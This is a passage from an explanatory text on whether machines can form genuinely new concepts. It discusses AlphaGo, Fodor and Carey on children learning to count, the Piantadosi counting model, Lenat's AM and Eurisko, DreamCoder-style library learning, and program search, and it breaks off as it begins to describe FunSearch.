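Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar gap in a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50–65% in its deeper ones. The deeper layers may contain better concepts than ours, or they may store the same information in a form that is harder to read. The teaching experiment is valuable because it tests whether a concept is useful, not only whether it looks unfamiliar.

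### Is this insight?

Halina compares AlphaGo with animals that seem to solve problems by insight, that is, to reach a complete solution without trial and error. In one experiment, a raven sees food hanging from a perch on a long string. Some ravens reach the food on their first attempt by repeatedly pulling up a length of string and standing on it. Psychologists usually explain such behaviour by saying that the animal can try out actions in its head and understands general properties of objects, such as weight and rigidity, that carry over to new situations.

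Halina argues that AlphaGo has something like the first ability. Its tree search tries out and rejects moves without playing them on the real board, and a bonus for neglected moves takes the search beyond what worked in training. AlphaGo had already gone through a great deal of trial and error in many millions of games, but the position before Move 37 was new, and AlphaGo had to evaluate the move there by simulation. A more serious difference from a raven is that people gave AlphaGo the exact rules for its simulations, whereas the raven has to know from experience how string behaves.

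AlphaGo lacks the second ability. Tibetan Go gives extra points to a player who occupies all four corners. A human player can adapt to this within minutes, but AlphaGo could not. AlphaZero can learn several games, but it has to train on each one separately and carries nothing over from one to another. KataGo's developer trained it on several board sizes and sets of rules, and it can play them all, so some of this narrowness comes from the training. But KataGo still can't apply what it learned about Go to anything else.

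Halina concludes that AlphaGo doesn't have insight as animals do, but she credits it with transformational creativity, the kind that machines can't have if the fixed-ingredients objection is right. Her argument depends on Boden's definition of a conceptual space as a way of thinking familiar to some social group. Go players had proverbs such as "the second line is the route to defeat", but AlphaGo repeatedly played along the second line and won. It also left corner sequences unfinished to play elsewhere, when professionals thought they had to continue. Halina suggests that proverbs help people learn but also make it harder to see other possibilities, much as people given a box of tacks may not think to use the box as a shelf.

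A defender of the objection would say that the space is the set of legal games, and that AlphaGo only explored it. Exploration and transformation are both correct descriptions, because they refer to different spaces. AlphaGo changed people's understanding of Go without changing the rules. Halina is right that a transformation took place on Boden's definition, although the players completed it by giving up their old beliefs. The defender's definition awkwardly implies that no human could ever have had a transformational idea about Go either.

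### Inventing a game as good as Go

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has proposed a harder test: inventing a game as good as Go. Google DeepMind (2026) calls Move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential, but says that true invention would require creating a game of similar depth, not only a new strategy. Each candidate would then be a set of rules instead of a move, so the objection that the rules are fixed would no longer apply in its original form.

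In 2007 Cameron Browne's program Ludi, which evolved new board games by recombining the rules of existing ones, produced Yavalath. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons. Four in a row wins, but three in a row loses, so a player can make a threat that the opponent can only block by making three in a row. A publisher later sold the game. In 2024 Graham Todd and colleagues presented GAVEL, in which a language model rewrites parts of existing games and the system keeps a varied collection of the most promising results. In 2020 Nenad Tomašev and colleagues, including the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, had AlphaZero learn nine variants of chess from scratch to see how each would play. People had chosen the variants, but AlphaZero could show within days what strong play looked like, which human players would have needed years to work out.

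None of these games has anything like Go's depth or following. They all predate the models of late 2026, so they are weak evidence about what those models could do. But they do show how hard it is to specify what makes Go good, even though the objective of winning is easy to write down. One could measure depth by training players of increasing strength and counting the levels, with each level beating the one below in, say, three games out of four. But a contest in multiplying long numbers would also have many levels, and hardly anyone would want to play it for a lifetime. Adding a penalty for long rules wouldn't help, because the rules of multiplication are short too. Browne's program scored games partly on qualities such as drama and uncertainty, using weights based on what human players had said they enjoyed.

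## How children learn to count

In most of the cases so far, people formed the concept. For example, Krenn's team drew a general method from Melvin's design, and Go players revised their proverbs after watching AlphaGo. Crediting people with these concepts assumes that they can acquire concepts they previously had no way to express, but the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that they can't. If he was right, the fixed-ingredients objection applies to people as well as machines.

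### Fodor's argument

Suppose someone shows you some cards, tells you which of them are "blicks" and asks you to work out what a blick is. You guess that blicks are red, find a red card that isn't a blick, and then guess that blicks are red and square. If the second guess is right, you have learned a new word. But you already had the ideas of red, square and "and", or you couldn't have made the guess.

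Fodor thought that all learning of concepts works like this. The developmental psychologist Susan Carey (2014), in *On Learning New Primitives in the Language of Thought*, quotes a version of his argument by the philosopher Georges Rey. It runs roughly as follows:

1. All learning consists of forming hypotheses and confirming them.
2. A learner can form a hypothesis about a new concept only by combining concepts it already has, using logic it already has.
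3. Nobody can define most single-word concepts, such as "dog", by combining other concepts.
4. So a learner could test the right hypothesis about what a dog is only if it already had the concept "dog".
5. Therefore nobody learns such concepts, and they must be innate.

The first two premises are enough for the fixed-ingredients objection. The expressive power of a system is the set of all concepts it could define from its primitives and rules of combination. If learning only selects from this set, it can't enlarge it, just as a route planner can't add to the list of tours. The third premise leads to the much odder conclusion, which Carey calls "Mad Dog Nativism", that nearly all of the more than 500,000 single-word concepts in the *Oxford English Dictionary* are innate.

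None of the premises is about machines, so the argument can't show that people invent concepts but computers don't. Anyone who thinks people gain new concepts has to reject a premise and then check whether that premise also fails for machines.

### From "three" to "seven"

Counting is a good test case because psychologists know the stages children go through, which Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) summarise in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*. Young children can often recite the number words up to "six" or beyond without knowing what they mean. A child at the "two-knower" stage can hand over one or two toys when asked, but grabs a handful when asked for three or more. Children take about a year to learn the first three or four words in this way. Then, at about three and a half, they suddenly work out the rest of the list.

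Das, Cheyette and colleagues point out in *One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend* that this leap is less complete than it looks. Many children who can hand over any number of toys on request still can't say whether six or nine is more.

Babies start with at least two ways of representing number. One keeps track of up to three or four separate objects, and the other estimates larger quantities roughly. Neither can represent exactly seven. Some researchers therefore doubted that a child could get from these systems to whole numbers, since no known kind of learning seemed able to do it. Carey (2004) proposed "bootstrapping" to fill this gap:

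1. The child memorises the number words as a string of sounds. At this point the list is only a placeholder, a fixed order of words without meanings.
2. The child connects the first few words with mental pictures of small sets, so "one" goes with {X} and "two" with {X, X}.
3. The child notices that going one word further along the list corresponds to adding one object.
4. The child applies this rule to the rest of the list, so "seven" comes to mean one more than six.

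Carey rejects Fodor's first two premises. Memorising a phone number doesn't involve testing hypotheses, and neither does an animal learning to avoid a food that once made it sick. In her view, such learning can provide new primitives that the learner couldn't have defined using the old ones. Children learn the number list by rote and learn most of its meaning later.

Rey replies that the child had the concept "seven" all along, in the sense of having the potential to use it, and that bootstrapping only made it available. Carey rightly answers that this makes having a concept trivial, because every baby would then have "quark" and "democracy", since some babies grow up to use them.

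Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2006) made a more serious criticism in *Giving the boot to the bootstrap*, where they argued that bootstrapping is circular. To consider the rule in step 4, a child must already be able to think of "one more than n" for any n, which is most of what the child is supposed to be learning. The first three number words also fit other rules, such as one in which the numbers start again after ten, so that "eleven" means one. In one interview, a child insisted on a similar rule, in which the numbers stop at "million and ninety-nine" and then go back to zero.

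In *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, Carey (2008) replied that her critics misunderstood what can be a precursor of a concept. Piantadosi and his colleagues answered by building a computer model that learns to count.

### A program that learns to count

In the model, a candidate is a small program that takes a set of objects and returns a number word. The search builds these programs from 15 primitives:

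- Three tests check whether a set has exactly one, two or three members.
- Four operations on sets combine two sets, find what they share, remove one from another, or pick out a single member.
- Four logical operations are "and", "or", "not" and "if".
- Three operations on the number list find the next word, find the previous word, and check whether two words are the same.
- Recursion lets a program run itself on another set.

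With enough examples, the model arrives at this program:

> If the set has exactly one thing in it, answer "one". Otherwise, take one thing away, run this whole program on what is left, and answer with the next word in the list.

Given three cups, the program takes one away and runs itself on the other two, then takes another away and runs itself on the last. The single cup gives "one", so the pair gives the next word, "two", and the original set gives "three". The same few instructions work for any number of cups, as long as the list has enough words. Many other programs are possible, including one that calls every set of more than one object "two", and one that starts again at "one" after five.

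The search starts with one program, changes a piece of it at random and compares the two versions. It keeps the new version if it scores better, and sometimes if it scores worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. Piantadosi and colleagues ran it for a million steps at a time. The model is meant to show what an ideal learner would believe after a given amount of evidence, and they don't claim that children search like this.

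The score comes from Bayes' rule:

P(program | examples) ∝ P(program) × P(examples | program).

The first factor on the right is larger for simpler programs, with an extra penalty for recursion because it takes more memory. The second measures how well the program fits the examples, each of which pairs a set with a word. A typical run uses a 75% chance that the word fits the set and a 25% chance that it is a random choice from ten words. An example therefore has a probability of 0.75 + 0.25/10 = 0.775 if the program gives the word that was used, and 0.25/10 = 0.025 if it gives a different one. If the program gives no answer, the probability is 1/10. Giving no answer therefore scores better than giving a wrong one, so the model at the two-knower stage leaves larger sets without a word instead of calling them all "two".

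A rough calculation shows why the move to counting takes a while. A program with only the words "one", "two" and "three" doesn't use recursion, which gives it an advantage over the counting program of about e²⁵, or 70 billion, to one. The two programs give the same words for sets of up to three, so only larger sets can reduce this advantage. Each larger set with the right word multiplies the odds in favour of counting by 0.775/0.1 = 7.75, and each one with a wrong word divides them by 0.1/0.025 = 4. With the usual mixture of right and wrong words, about 20 larger sets are enough to cancel the advantage.

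Larger numbers are rare in speech to young children. *Cognitive Primitives and Bayesian Number Word Learning* (Riley, Savelson and Singh, 2023) gives the word counts behind the model: "one" accounts for 68% of the number words up to ten, and "four" to "ten" together for only 12%. At that rate, about 170 examples would include twenty sets of four or more. The model needs somewhat fewer, because the counting program is also a little shorter than its rival. By 200 examples, the best counting program had a probability of about 39%, and most of its closest competitors were versions of the same idea. A program that covered only the first three number words had a probability of about 1 in 150,000.

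The model also goes through the stages in the same order as children. It starts with the simplest programs, such as one that labels every set "one". It then moves to programs that use one, two and then three number words correctly, because the lowest numbers are the most common, and finally it switches to counting. The order is a stronger result than the timing of the switch, which depends on the recursion penalty. Piantadosi and colleagues could vary the penalty by a factor of more than 10¹⁹ and still get roughly the same stages, but without it the model starts counting soon after learning "one".

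### What was in the model from the start

Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013), in *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?*, object that the model only recombines a preselected set of primitives. The counting program relies mainly on two of these, recursion and the number list. Rips and colleagues conclude that the model isn't an example of bootstrapping in Carey's sense, and that it supports Fodor's claim that learning doesn't increase expressive power. They add that what the model learns is compatible with the numbers stopping at ten or looping back to one.

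Piantadosi and colleagues had anticipated much of this. None of their primitives turns the meaning of one number into the meaning of the next. The "next word" operation only moves along a list of sounds, and recursion runs whatever program the learner is considering, right or wrong. When they labelled sets of six "one", sets of seven "two" and so on, the model learned to start again after five. They say the novelty comes from combining the primitives in a new way. They admit they didn't model how children learn that the list never returns to an old word, though they suggest similar methods would work.

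This answers the charge of circularity well, because the rule "one more than n" was not among the ingredients. It doesn't refute Fodor, since the counting program was in the search space from the beginning. They also disagree with Fodor for a different reason than Carey does. They accept that new concepts are combinations of old ones, but doubt that words like "bureaucrat" are exceptions. They argue that if the mind is a kind of computer, a rich enough set of primitives could express any such concept as a program, though they haven't written the one for "bureaucrat".

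The choice of primitives matters. Riley and colleagues reran the model with 11 changes to the primitives or the word frequencies. Seven of the altered versions learned to count, all by using recursion. Only one of these passed through the stages seen in children, and it added a "four-knower" stage before the leap. The model never learned to count without the test for a single object. However, these runs lasted only 50,000 steps, and Riley and colleagues think that some of the versions that failed might have learned to count with more time.

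Some evidence suggests that children have general abilities of the kind the model assumes. Pitt, Leib and colleagues (2026), in *Children use algorithm induction to discover patterns in data*, tested children in the United States and among the Tsimane', an indigenous people of the Bolivian Amazon. An experimenter sorted coloured balls into bins according to a pattern, and the children continued it without instruction. Pitt and colleagues then hid each of a child's moves in turn and looked for a short program that fitted the others. Among the 57 children who had not yet mastered counting, the best programs predicted the hidden move 90% of the time. Children can therefore pick up rules in unfamiliar material before they can count. But alternating between colours is simpler than a program that calls itself, so this doesn't show that they already have recursion.

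### Expressible and reachable

A concept is expressible if some combination of the available primitives defines it. It is reachable if the learner can find that combination with the time, memory and evidence it has. Fodor's argument is about which concepts are expressible, but most of what we call learning changes which ones are reachable.

To teach the counting model the system that starts again after five, Piantadosi and colleagues made the search try certain recursive definitions more often. This changed what the model was likely to try, but not what it could express or how it scored a program. The test for two objects also adds nothing to what the model can express, because a set has two members if exactly one is left after taking one away. Yet when Riley and colleagues removed the tests for two and three objects, the model went straight from knowing "one" to counting.

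The number of possible strings of symbols grows quickly with their length. The counting program has ten symbols, each chosen from about 27, including the number words. That makes 27¹⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁴, possible strings, and a computer checking a million a second would take more than six years. Strings of twenty symbols would take about 10¹⁵ years. Riley and colleagues' unaltered model found the counting program in about 8,700 steps, because its grammar rules out most strings and it can improve a program piece by piece.

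Fodor concluded that learning can't add to what a learner can express. This is true if the learner's primitives are enough to write any computer program. But a concept can still be new to the learner, just as a book can be new even though every possible page could be listed. Fodor's conclusion doesn't explain why a two-year-old can't understand "seven" and a four-year-old can, and it gives no reason to expect less from a machine than from a child.

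The distinction doesn't help a learner whose primitives are too limited. The counting model, for example, can only return number words. The distinction also doesn't explain where the primitives come from. People chose them for the model, while children get theirs from evolution and earlier learning. Fodor could still ask how anything acquires a primitive that it can't define, and Carey's examples of learning without hypotheses are a better answer than the counting model.

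Das and colleagues have tried to model Carey's account more closely. They agree that earlier models built in what Fodor objects to. In their model, the learner at the three-knower stage finds that two steps along the number list match two additions of an object. Storing "two" and "three" as "one more than the last" then takes less memory than storing them as separate facts. Applying this pattern to the whole list creates a new type of object, in which "five" means one more than "four" and the learner needn't picture five things. The learner has general abilities such as recursion throughout, but they are hard to use until something like the number list prompts their use.

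This version has some experimental support from a study, cited by Das and colleagues, in which extra counting practice with numbers up to three helped three-knowers make the leap sooner. The 2012 model can't explain this, because a three-knower already labels those sets correctly and only larger sets are evidence for the new program. Carey's analogy between words and objects therefore seems closer to what children do. It still doesn't fully answer Fodor, because it changes how easily the learner can reach the final number system, but the model still chooses that system from 75 that the researchers specified.

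### Random search or goals?

How much a learner can discover depends on how it comes up with candidate ideas. In a 2015 debate available from MIT OpenCourseWare, Tomer Ullman defended random search as a model of how children form theories, and the psychologist Laura Schulz argued that random search leaves out something essential.

Ullman's example is a child playing with identical-looking blocks, some of which stick together. The child could memorise which pairs stick, but this wouldn't help with a new block. A better theory is that there are "shmagnets", which stick to each other and to "shmetals", while shmetals don't stick to each other. For 20 blocks, the theory replaces 190 facts about pairs with 20 labels and a few rules. It also makes predictions, since a new block that sticks to a shmetal must be a shmagnet. Ullman suggested that children find such theories much as the counting model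 finds its programs, by changing a rule at random and usually keeping the change if it helps.

Schulz replied that the space of theories is infinite and children are too quick to be searching it at random. Her daughter, aged about three and a half, heard on a plane that passengers had to turn off their phones, and immediately said this was because it would be too noisy to hear once the plane took off. The answer is wrong, but it would explain the rule if it were true. Random changes to what the child knew would more often produce ideas such as "planes and phones are both made of metal", which would not explain the rule. Schulz thinks the problem narrows the search, because people know what kind of answer they need before they have one. Even a question word helps, since "where" calls for a place and "who" for a person.

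She also described an experiment with a machine that could make a ball on a screen either glide or jump. Some of its controls moved smoothly and others had only two positions. The children didn't see which control caused which effect, and none of the controls actually caused either one. The children still tended to match smooth controls with gliding and two-position controls with jumping. This fits her view, but she acknowledged that the children were choosing from the options in front of them, not inventing new ones.

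Ullman agreed that completely random search over all theories wouldn't work, and suggested several improvements. People may reject huge numbers of bad ideas without noticing, and graphics chips could already test about a million theories a second. A program could change the part of a theory that conflicts with new evidence, reuse useful pieces of earlier solutions, or build a small search space from relevant examples. Ullman had made a simple program that recombined words from film titles, and the audience couldn't tell whether it or a person had come up with "Legend of Paris" for a romantic drama. He admitted leaving out its worse titles, such as "Legend of Legend".

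Schulz liked this last idea but said it only works when there are past examples. If you ask people how manufacturers put the stripes on peppermints, someone might suggest a swinging pendulum, which would at least make a regular pattern. They would get that idea from the need for something regular, not from examples of other sweets.

Both sides accept random search within a suitable space and disagree mainly about how a learner finds that space. Language models now do part of what Schulz wanted by generating candidates from a description of the problem. GPT-6.2, for example, proposed how a new protein might fit its target before searching for shapes. But language models have also learned from an enormous number of past solutions, so their success doesn't show that a goal can guide the search without past solutions to learn from.

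## Programs that add new concepts to their own vocabulary

The model that learned to count ended with the same 15 primitives it started with. It found a good program but couldn't use it as a building block for the next one. Other systems define new terms from existing ones, store them, and use them in further definitions, so the machine itself writes down the candidate for a new concept.

### From sets to prime numbers

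The best-known early example is AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford. The program started with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as set, union and equality, and about 250 rules of thumb (Lenat, 1976). It had no concept of a number or a proof. Each concept had about 25 slots for details such as its definition, examples and generalisations, and most slots were blank at the start. AM kept a list of tasks, such as "fill in examples of set union", and repeatedly carried out the one with the highest priority. Each task could fill a slot, add tasks to the list or create a new concept with blank slots of its own.

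Each task came with reasons for doing it, and each reason had a rating. If the ratings were R₁, R₂ and so on, the priority was

√(R₁² + R₂² + …)/1000 × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C),

where A, F and C were the worth of the type of action, the slot and the concept. In one of Lenat's examples, the reasons were worth 200, 300, 200 and 500, which makes the first factor 0.648. With A = 100, F = 700 and C = 800, the second factor is 630 and the priority is 408. AM would then spend up to about 41 seconds on the task, one second for every ten points. Lenat had guessed the formula and saw no justification for its exact form. When he made AM alternate between the best task and a random one, it only slowed down by half, though it no longer looked like a rational researcher.

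AM got from sets to prime numbers as follows:

1. It looked for examples of equal things and found very few. One of its rules recommended generalising any concept with few examples.
2. Two lists are equal if their first items are equal and the rest of one list equals the rest of the other. Without the condition on first items, this becomes a test of whether the lists have the same length. AM generalised equality to "same size".
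3. Another rule looked for a standard form, so that two lists would have the same size exactly when their standard forms were equal. AM replaced every item with the letter T. A list of three animals and a list of three cups both became (T T T). Lenat named these standard forms "Numbers".
4. AM applied its set operations to them. Union led to addition, and replacing every T in one collection with a copy of another led to multiplication. AM later reached multiplication in three other ways, and this coincidence raised its worth.
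5. A rule about inverting interesting operations led from multiplication to divisors.
6. A rule about extreme cases led AM to look for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with no divisors, only the number 1 with one, and 24 examples with two. It also found 11 numbers with three divisors, and all of them were squares.
7. AM took the square roots of those 11 numbers and found that each root had exactly two divisors. It put the chance of a coincidence below one in a thousand and raised the worth of "numbers with 2 divisors" from 100 to 600. The user then told it to call them "Primes".

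AM then conjectured that every number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. It applied the same approach to addition and arrived at Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Lenat (1977) reports in *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour. None of the mathematics it found on its own was new. It did propose studying numbers with unusually many divisors, which Lenat had not come across, but the mathematician Ramanujan had investigated them decades earlier.

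All this was in the search space from the beginning, as a defender of the fixed-ingredients objection can point out. Haase (1986) calculates in *Discovery Systems* that the first definition of multiplication was one step from AM's starting concepts and the definition of divisors only five, so an exhaustive search would have found both. But it would also have produced a huge number of useless definitions. In Haase's view, the concepts AM had defined along the way made it possible to recognise the later ones as interesting.

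If a program starts with 115 concepts and makes a new one from every ordered pair, the first round produces 115² = 13,225 new concepts and the second produces about 180 million. A program that builds on its own definitions therefore has to be very selective about which ones it keeps.

### The rules or the language?

AM's success was controversial because it was hard to tell what had caused it. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that AM's techniques were obscure despite its impressive performance. They complained that AI researchers often publish a theory that doesn't match their program in detail, then treat the program's success as evidence for the theory. Some of AM's published rules depended on undefined phrases such as "structurally similar". Another rule raised the priority of anything the user had recently mentioned, so a user could steer the program without meaning to.

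Lenat accepted many of the detailed criticisms. The 242 rules he had published were really about 150 pieces of code, some very large. He maintained that the main loop was as simple as he had described, and there is some evidence that he hadn't tuned the rules to produce primes. The rule about extreme cases also led AM to define disjoint sets, which have no members in common. When Lenat added a couple of dozen concepts from plane geometry, AM was almost as productive and found concepts such as parallel lines and similar triangles.

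In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown offered a different explanation that gives the rules less credit. AM's concepts were short programs in Lisp, a programming language based on mathematical functions. A small change to a Lisp program that does something mathematical often produces another that does too. For example, deleting one condition turned equality into "same size". Lenat conceded that any system producing enough short Lisp programs would produce some that an observer could interpret as mathematical concepts. The meaning of AM's concepts therefore came partly from the notation and partly from the person reading them.

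Lenat's next program, Eurisko, provides a rough test of this explanation. He wanted it to discover new rules of thumb as AM had discovered mathematical concepts. Lenat reports in *EURISKO* (1983) that the same kinds of change almost always produced useless rules when each rule was a large block of Lisp code. He then designed a language that divided each rule into dozens of slots for its conditions, actions and other properties, and small changes usually made sense again. Eurisko later worked in eight areas. It designed the patented three-dimensional chip that Boden mentions, and its fleets won the American championship of a space-battle game in 1981 and 1982.

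A similar method failed in one language and worked in another, which is good evidence that the representation mattered. Lenat designed the better language himself, so the result also supports the fixed-ingredients objection to some extent.

Both programs eventually stopped producing useful ideas. AM could define new concepts, but it could rarely create good rules for exploring them, and its rules about sets were little help with number theory. Lenat described rules of thumb as "compiled hindsight", which a program can't have about a field that is new to it. Eurisko was meant to solve this problem, but it too relied on people to encode knowledge about each field. Its attempts to improve its own control program always introduced bugs. Lenat later turned to Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand.

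*Discovery Systems*, a second paper by Haase (1987), identifies a more specific fault in AM. The step that turned lists into numbers worked only once, because it could recognise only a few kinds of change to a list's structure, and a row of identical Ts has almost no structure left to change. A better version would have defined the class of all lists with five items, the class with six, and so on. The program could then have grouped these classes in turn, for instance into odd and even. Haase concludes that a procedure that forms concepts must be able to take its own results as input. This seems right, but nobody established how much each problem contributed. In 1987 the computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because researchers hadn't done the follow-up studies that would have explained its successes and failures.

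HR, which Simon Colton developed in the late 1990s, continued this line of work, using a small set of general rules to make new concepts from existing ones. According to Johnson, one of its measures of interest favours conjectures that connect concepts not found together in other conjectures. HR defined "refactorable" numbers, which are divisible by the number of their divisors. For example, 12 has six divisors and is divisible by six. Colton published the idea as a machine invention, and then learned that two mathematicians had defined the same numbers in 1990.

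### What a name saves

AM and HR relied on people to define what makes a concept interesting. Library learning uses a simpler test. A piece of program is worth naming if doing so makes a collection of programs shorter.

Suppose an expression of ten symbols occurs six times. Writing it out each time takes 60 symbols. Defining a name for it takes 11 symbols, ten for the expression and one for the name, and using the name six times takes another six, for a total of 17. In general, an expression of k symbols that occurs n times takes nk symbols written out and k + 1 + n once named. Naming it saves space if (n − 1)(k − 1) is greater than 2. An expression that occurs twice must therefore have at least four symbols to be worth naming, and naming a four-symbol one saves a single symbol.

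The effect on search is much larger. Suppose there are 20 primitives, and the program we want contains the ten-symbol expression twice along with three other symbols. Without a name for that expression, the program is 23 symbols long, and there are 20²³, or about 8 × 10²⁹, strings of that length. With the name added as a 21st symbol, the program is five symbols long, and there are 21⁵, or about four million, strings of that length.

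But every name makes other searches harder, because there is one more symbol to try at each position. For a ten-symbol program that doesn't use the new name, the number of strings to search grows by a factor of (21/20)¹⁰, or about 1.6. A hundred useless names would increase it by a factor of 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. A good library must therefore be small, or the search needs a way to pick out the names likely to help with the task.

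### DreamCoder

Kevin Ellis and colleagues combined both solutions in *DreamCoder* (2021). People give the system a set of tasks, each specified by examples of inputs and outputs, and it repeats this cycle:

1. **Solve.** It searches for programs that fit the examples, trying the most probable ones first. A neural network looks at each task and estimates which primitives and library functions the solution will need.
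2. **Name.** It looks for pieces that recur in the solutions and adds them to the library if they reduce the combined length of the library and the programs.
3. **Train.** It trains the network on the tasks it has solved and on "dreams", which are new tasks that it makes by running random programs from its current library.

In the second step, DreamCoder rewrites programs in many equivalent ways to find patterns they share, including patterns with a gap where the programs differ. For example, one program might double every number in a list, and another might subtract one from every number. Each stops if the list is empty; otherwise, it changes the first number and runs itself on the rest. The change is different in each program and comes in the middle, so the two have no long unbroken piece in common. The pattern they share is "do something to every item", which programmers call *map*, and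 doubling or subtracting one fills the gap.

Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder on 20 exercises typical of beginners' programming courses, giving it only recursion and basic operations from the 1959 version of Lisp, such as taking the first item of a list. It solved all 20 in about five days on 64 processors. It first formed *fold*, which combines the items of a list into one result, as in adding them up, and then *unfold*, which builds a list from a starting value. It defined its other recursive functions, including *map* and the length of a list, in terms of these two. DreamCoder was not given this approach, though computer scientists already knew that much of functional programming can be built this way.

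In another test, the system started with arithmetic and general operations on lists and had to find 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from numerical examples. After eight cycles it had found 93% of them. Its library included vector operations and a general pattern for inverse-square laws, which it used for both gravity and electric force.

Adding new functions could greatly shorten the search for a program. In a set of list-processing tasks, DreamCoder built a function for the largest number in a list, then one for the nth largest, and used that to sort the list by taking the largest, the second largest and so on. It found this short sorting program in under ten minutes. The same program written in the original primitives has 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding it by brute force would take over 10⁷² years.

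Stitch, a 2023 program, finds pieces of code that programs share 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than earlier methods like DreamCoder's. In *LILO* (2024), Gabriel Grand and colleagues combined Stitch with a language model that writes programs and gives each library function a readable name and description. The names and descriptions helped the model use the functions, whereas the names "Numbers" and "Primes" had mainly helped the people watching AM.

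In 2025 Zora Wang and colleagues applied the idea to agents that carry out tasks on websites. Their agent turned successful sequences of actions into functions, checked that they worked, and saved them. It completed 23.5% more tasks than the same agent without saved functions. In *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025), George Tsoukalas and colleagues returned to AM's problem. They had a language model evolve programs that score how interesting a mathematical concept is, and reuse pieces of earlier scoring programs. The evolved scores led to more known concepts in number theory and algebra than fixed scores people had written.

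However, what a program saves may not be useful later. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), by Ian Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, examined LEGO-Prover, a system that stores lemmas (intermediate results) for use in later proofs. They found no evidence that it directly reused a stored lemma. Its advantage over simply asking the language model for a proof disappeared once they accounted for its extra computation. A claim that a machine has learned a concept therefore needs evidence that the machine reused the concept.

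### Definitions can always be replaced

In logic, an explicit definition introduces a new term as shorthand for an expression in the existing vocabulary. If "x is prime" means "x has exactly two divisors", anyone can replace the first phrase with the second wherever it occurs, including throughout a proof. The definition therefore doesn't let anyone state or prove anything about numbers that they couldn't before. Likewise, every function in DreamCoder's library expands into the 1959 operations and recursion, so the system could express the same programs on the first day as on the fifth. Fodor made the same point about children.

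But the expansion may be far too long to use. Let D₁ stand for two copies of some symbol, D₂ for two copies of D₁, and so on up to D₃₀. Thirty definitions of three symbols each take 90 symbols, but D₃₀ written out in full takes 2³⁰, or more than a billion. Lemmas can shorten things even more. In standard first-order logic, any proof can be rewritten without them, but in 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently showed that the rewritten proof may be longer by a tower of exponentials, 2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2 and so on. To show that this matters in practice, Lenat invites doubtful readers to state unique factorisation using only the language of sets. He adds that people often invent a definition when they notice a bulky phrase in a theorem and replace it with a single term, as library learning does.

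Definitions also affect what a learner concludes from the same evidence. Suppose a learner considers shorter rules more probable, as the counting model did, and chooses each symbol at random from 20. A ten-symbol rule has a probability of one in 20¹⁰. Naming the rule adds a 21st symbol, so its probability rises to one in 21, about 500 billion times higher. A learner with a name for primes who sees 3, 13 and 29 might guess "primes", while one without it would probably choose a simpler rule such as "odd numbers". Both could express either rule, but with these guesses the first would exclude 15 and the second would include it.

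### Is a useful abbreviation a concept?

Arguably, an abbreviation isn't a new concept, however useful it is. Franceschelli and Musolesi take a similar view of agents that write their own tools. Compression also favours pieces that occur often, which are not always the important ones. DreamCoder names a piece only after it has appeared in several solutions, so it can't pick out an idea whose value lies in problems that nobody has set yet. AM could, because its rules picked out extreme cases and surprising coincidences, but it also pursued many ideas that led nowhere. People also choose the tasks, and beginners' exercises involve doing something to every item in a list because the people who write them already know that *map* is useful.

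But most concepts in mathematics are replaceable too. Mathematicians can define primes, groups and continuous functions in set theory, then replace each term with its definition. If being replaceable means that DreamCoder's *fold* isn't a new concept, then hardly any concept in modern mathematics was new either. *Fold* and the inverse-square pattern also do what concepts are supposed to do, since they group cases together and help with new ones.

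The reply is the stronger argument, but it doesn't settle every question about novelty. DreamCoder formed *fold* without being given it, so the concept was new to the system, though programmers had used it for decades. The system also couldn't investigate why *fold* is so widely useful, or prove anything about it.

Johnson doubts that such cases fit Boden's division between exploring a space and transforming it. He asks whether building a vocabulary of parts within a large space might be more transformational than making a routine change to a trivial one. If DreamCoder's space is everything it can express, then it only explores that space, but what it can find in a week is very different by the fifth day from what it could find at the start.

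### Searching for short programs

Ventura and Brown, in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs* (2024), argue that creative systems should search for programs that produce works rather than for the works themselves. Their reason is density, the proportion of candidates that are good. About 7.6% of three-letter strings are English words, so random typing soon produces one. But of all possible books with 410 pages, 40 lines to a page and 80 characters to a line, they estimate that only about one in 10⁶⁵⁵⁹⁸⁰ consists entirely of English words, let alone makes sense. No search through finished books could succeed. There are far fewer short programs to search, and a short program can produce a long work.

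Lenat also attributed AM's results to density, meaning that an unusually high proportion of short Lisp programs express mathematical ideas. Library learning raises this density further by making useful programs shorter.

The same approach measures the novelty of a new work as the length of the shortest program that can produce it from existing works. A familiar tune moved up by two notes has little novelty, because "move everything up by two" is a short program. Random noise has a great deal of novelty, so novelty alone isn't enough. To measure value, Ventura and Brown draw on work by Brown and Tiasa Mondol, who look for things that a short program can produce only by running for a long time. This excludes trivial things, which a short program can produce quickly, and random things, which only a long program can produce.

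This rules out both repetition and noise, but it doesn't guarantee that the result is worth having. A short program could scramble a number a trillion times and print the result. There might be no quicker short description of that output, but it would still interest nobody. No general method can find the shortest program that produces a given work, so a real system has to use an approximation. DreamCoder, for example, measures a program's length in terms of its current library. It avoids worthless results because people have given it tasks to solve.

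## Searching for computer programs with FunSearch and AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind has built two systems, FunSearch (announced in December 2023) and AlphaEvolve (announced in May 2025), that search for short programs, as Ventura and Brown recommend. A language model writes the candidate programs. Both systems have beaten long-standing mathematical records. They are also the main examples in a newer version of the fixed-ingredients objection, according to which such systems find new things but cannot find new kinds of thing.

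### How the loop works

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, describe FunSearch's procedure:

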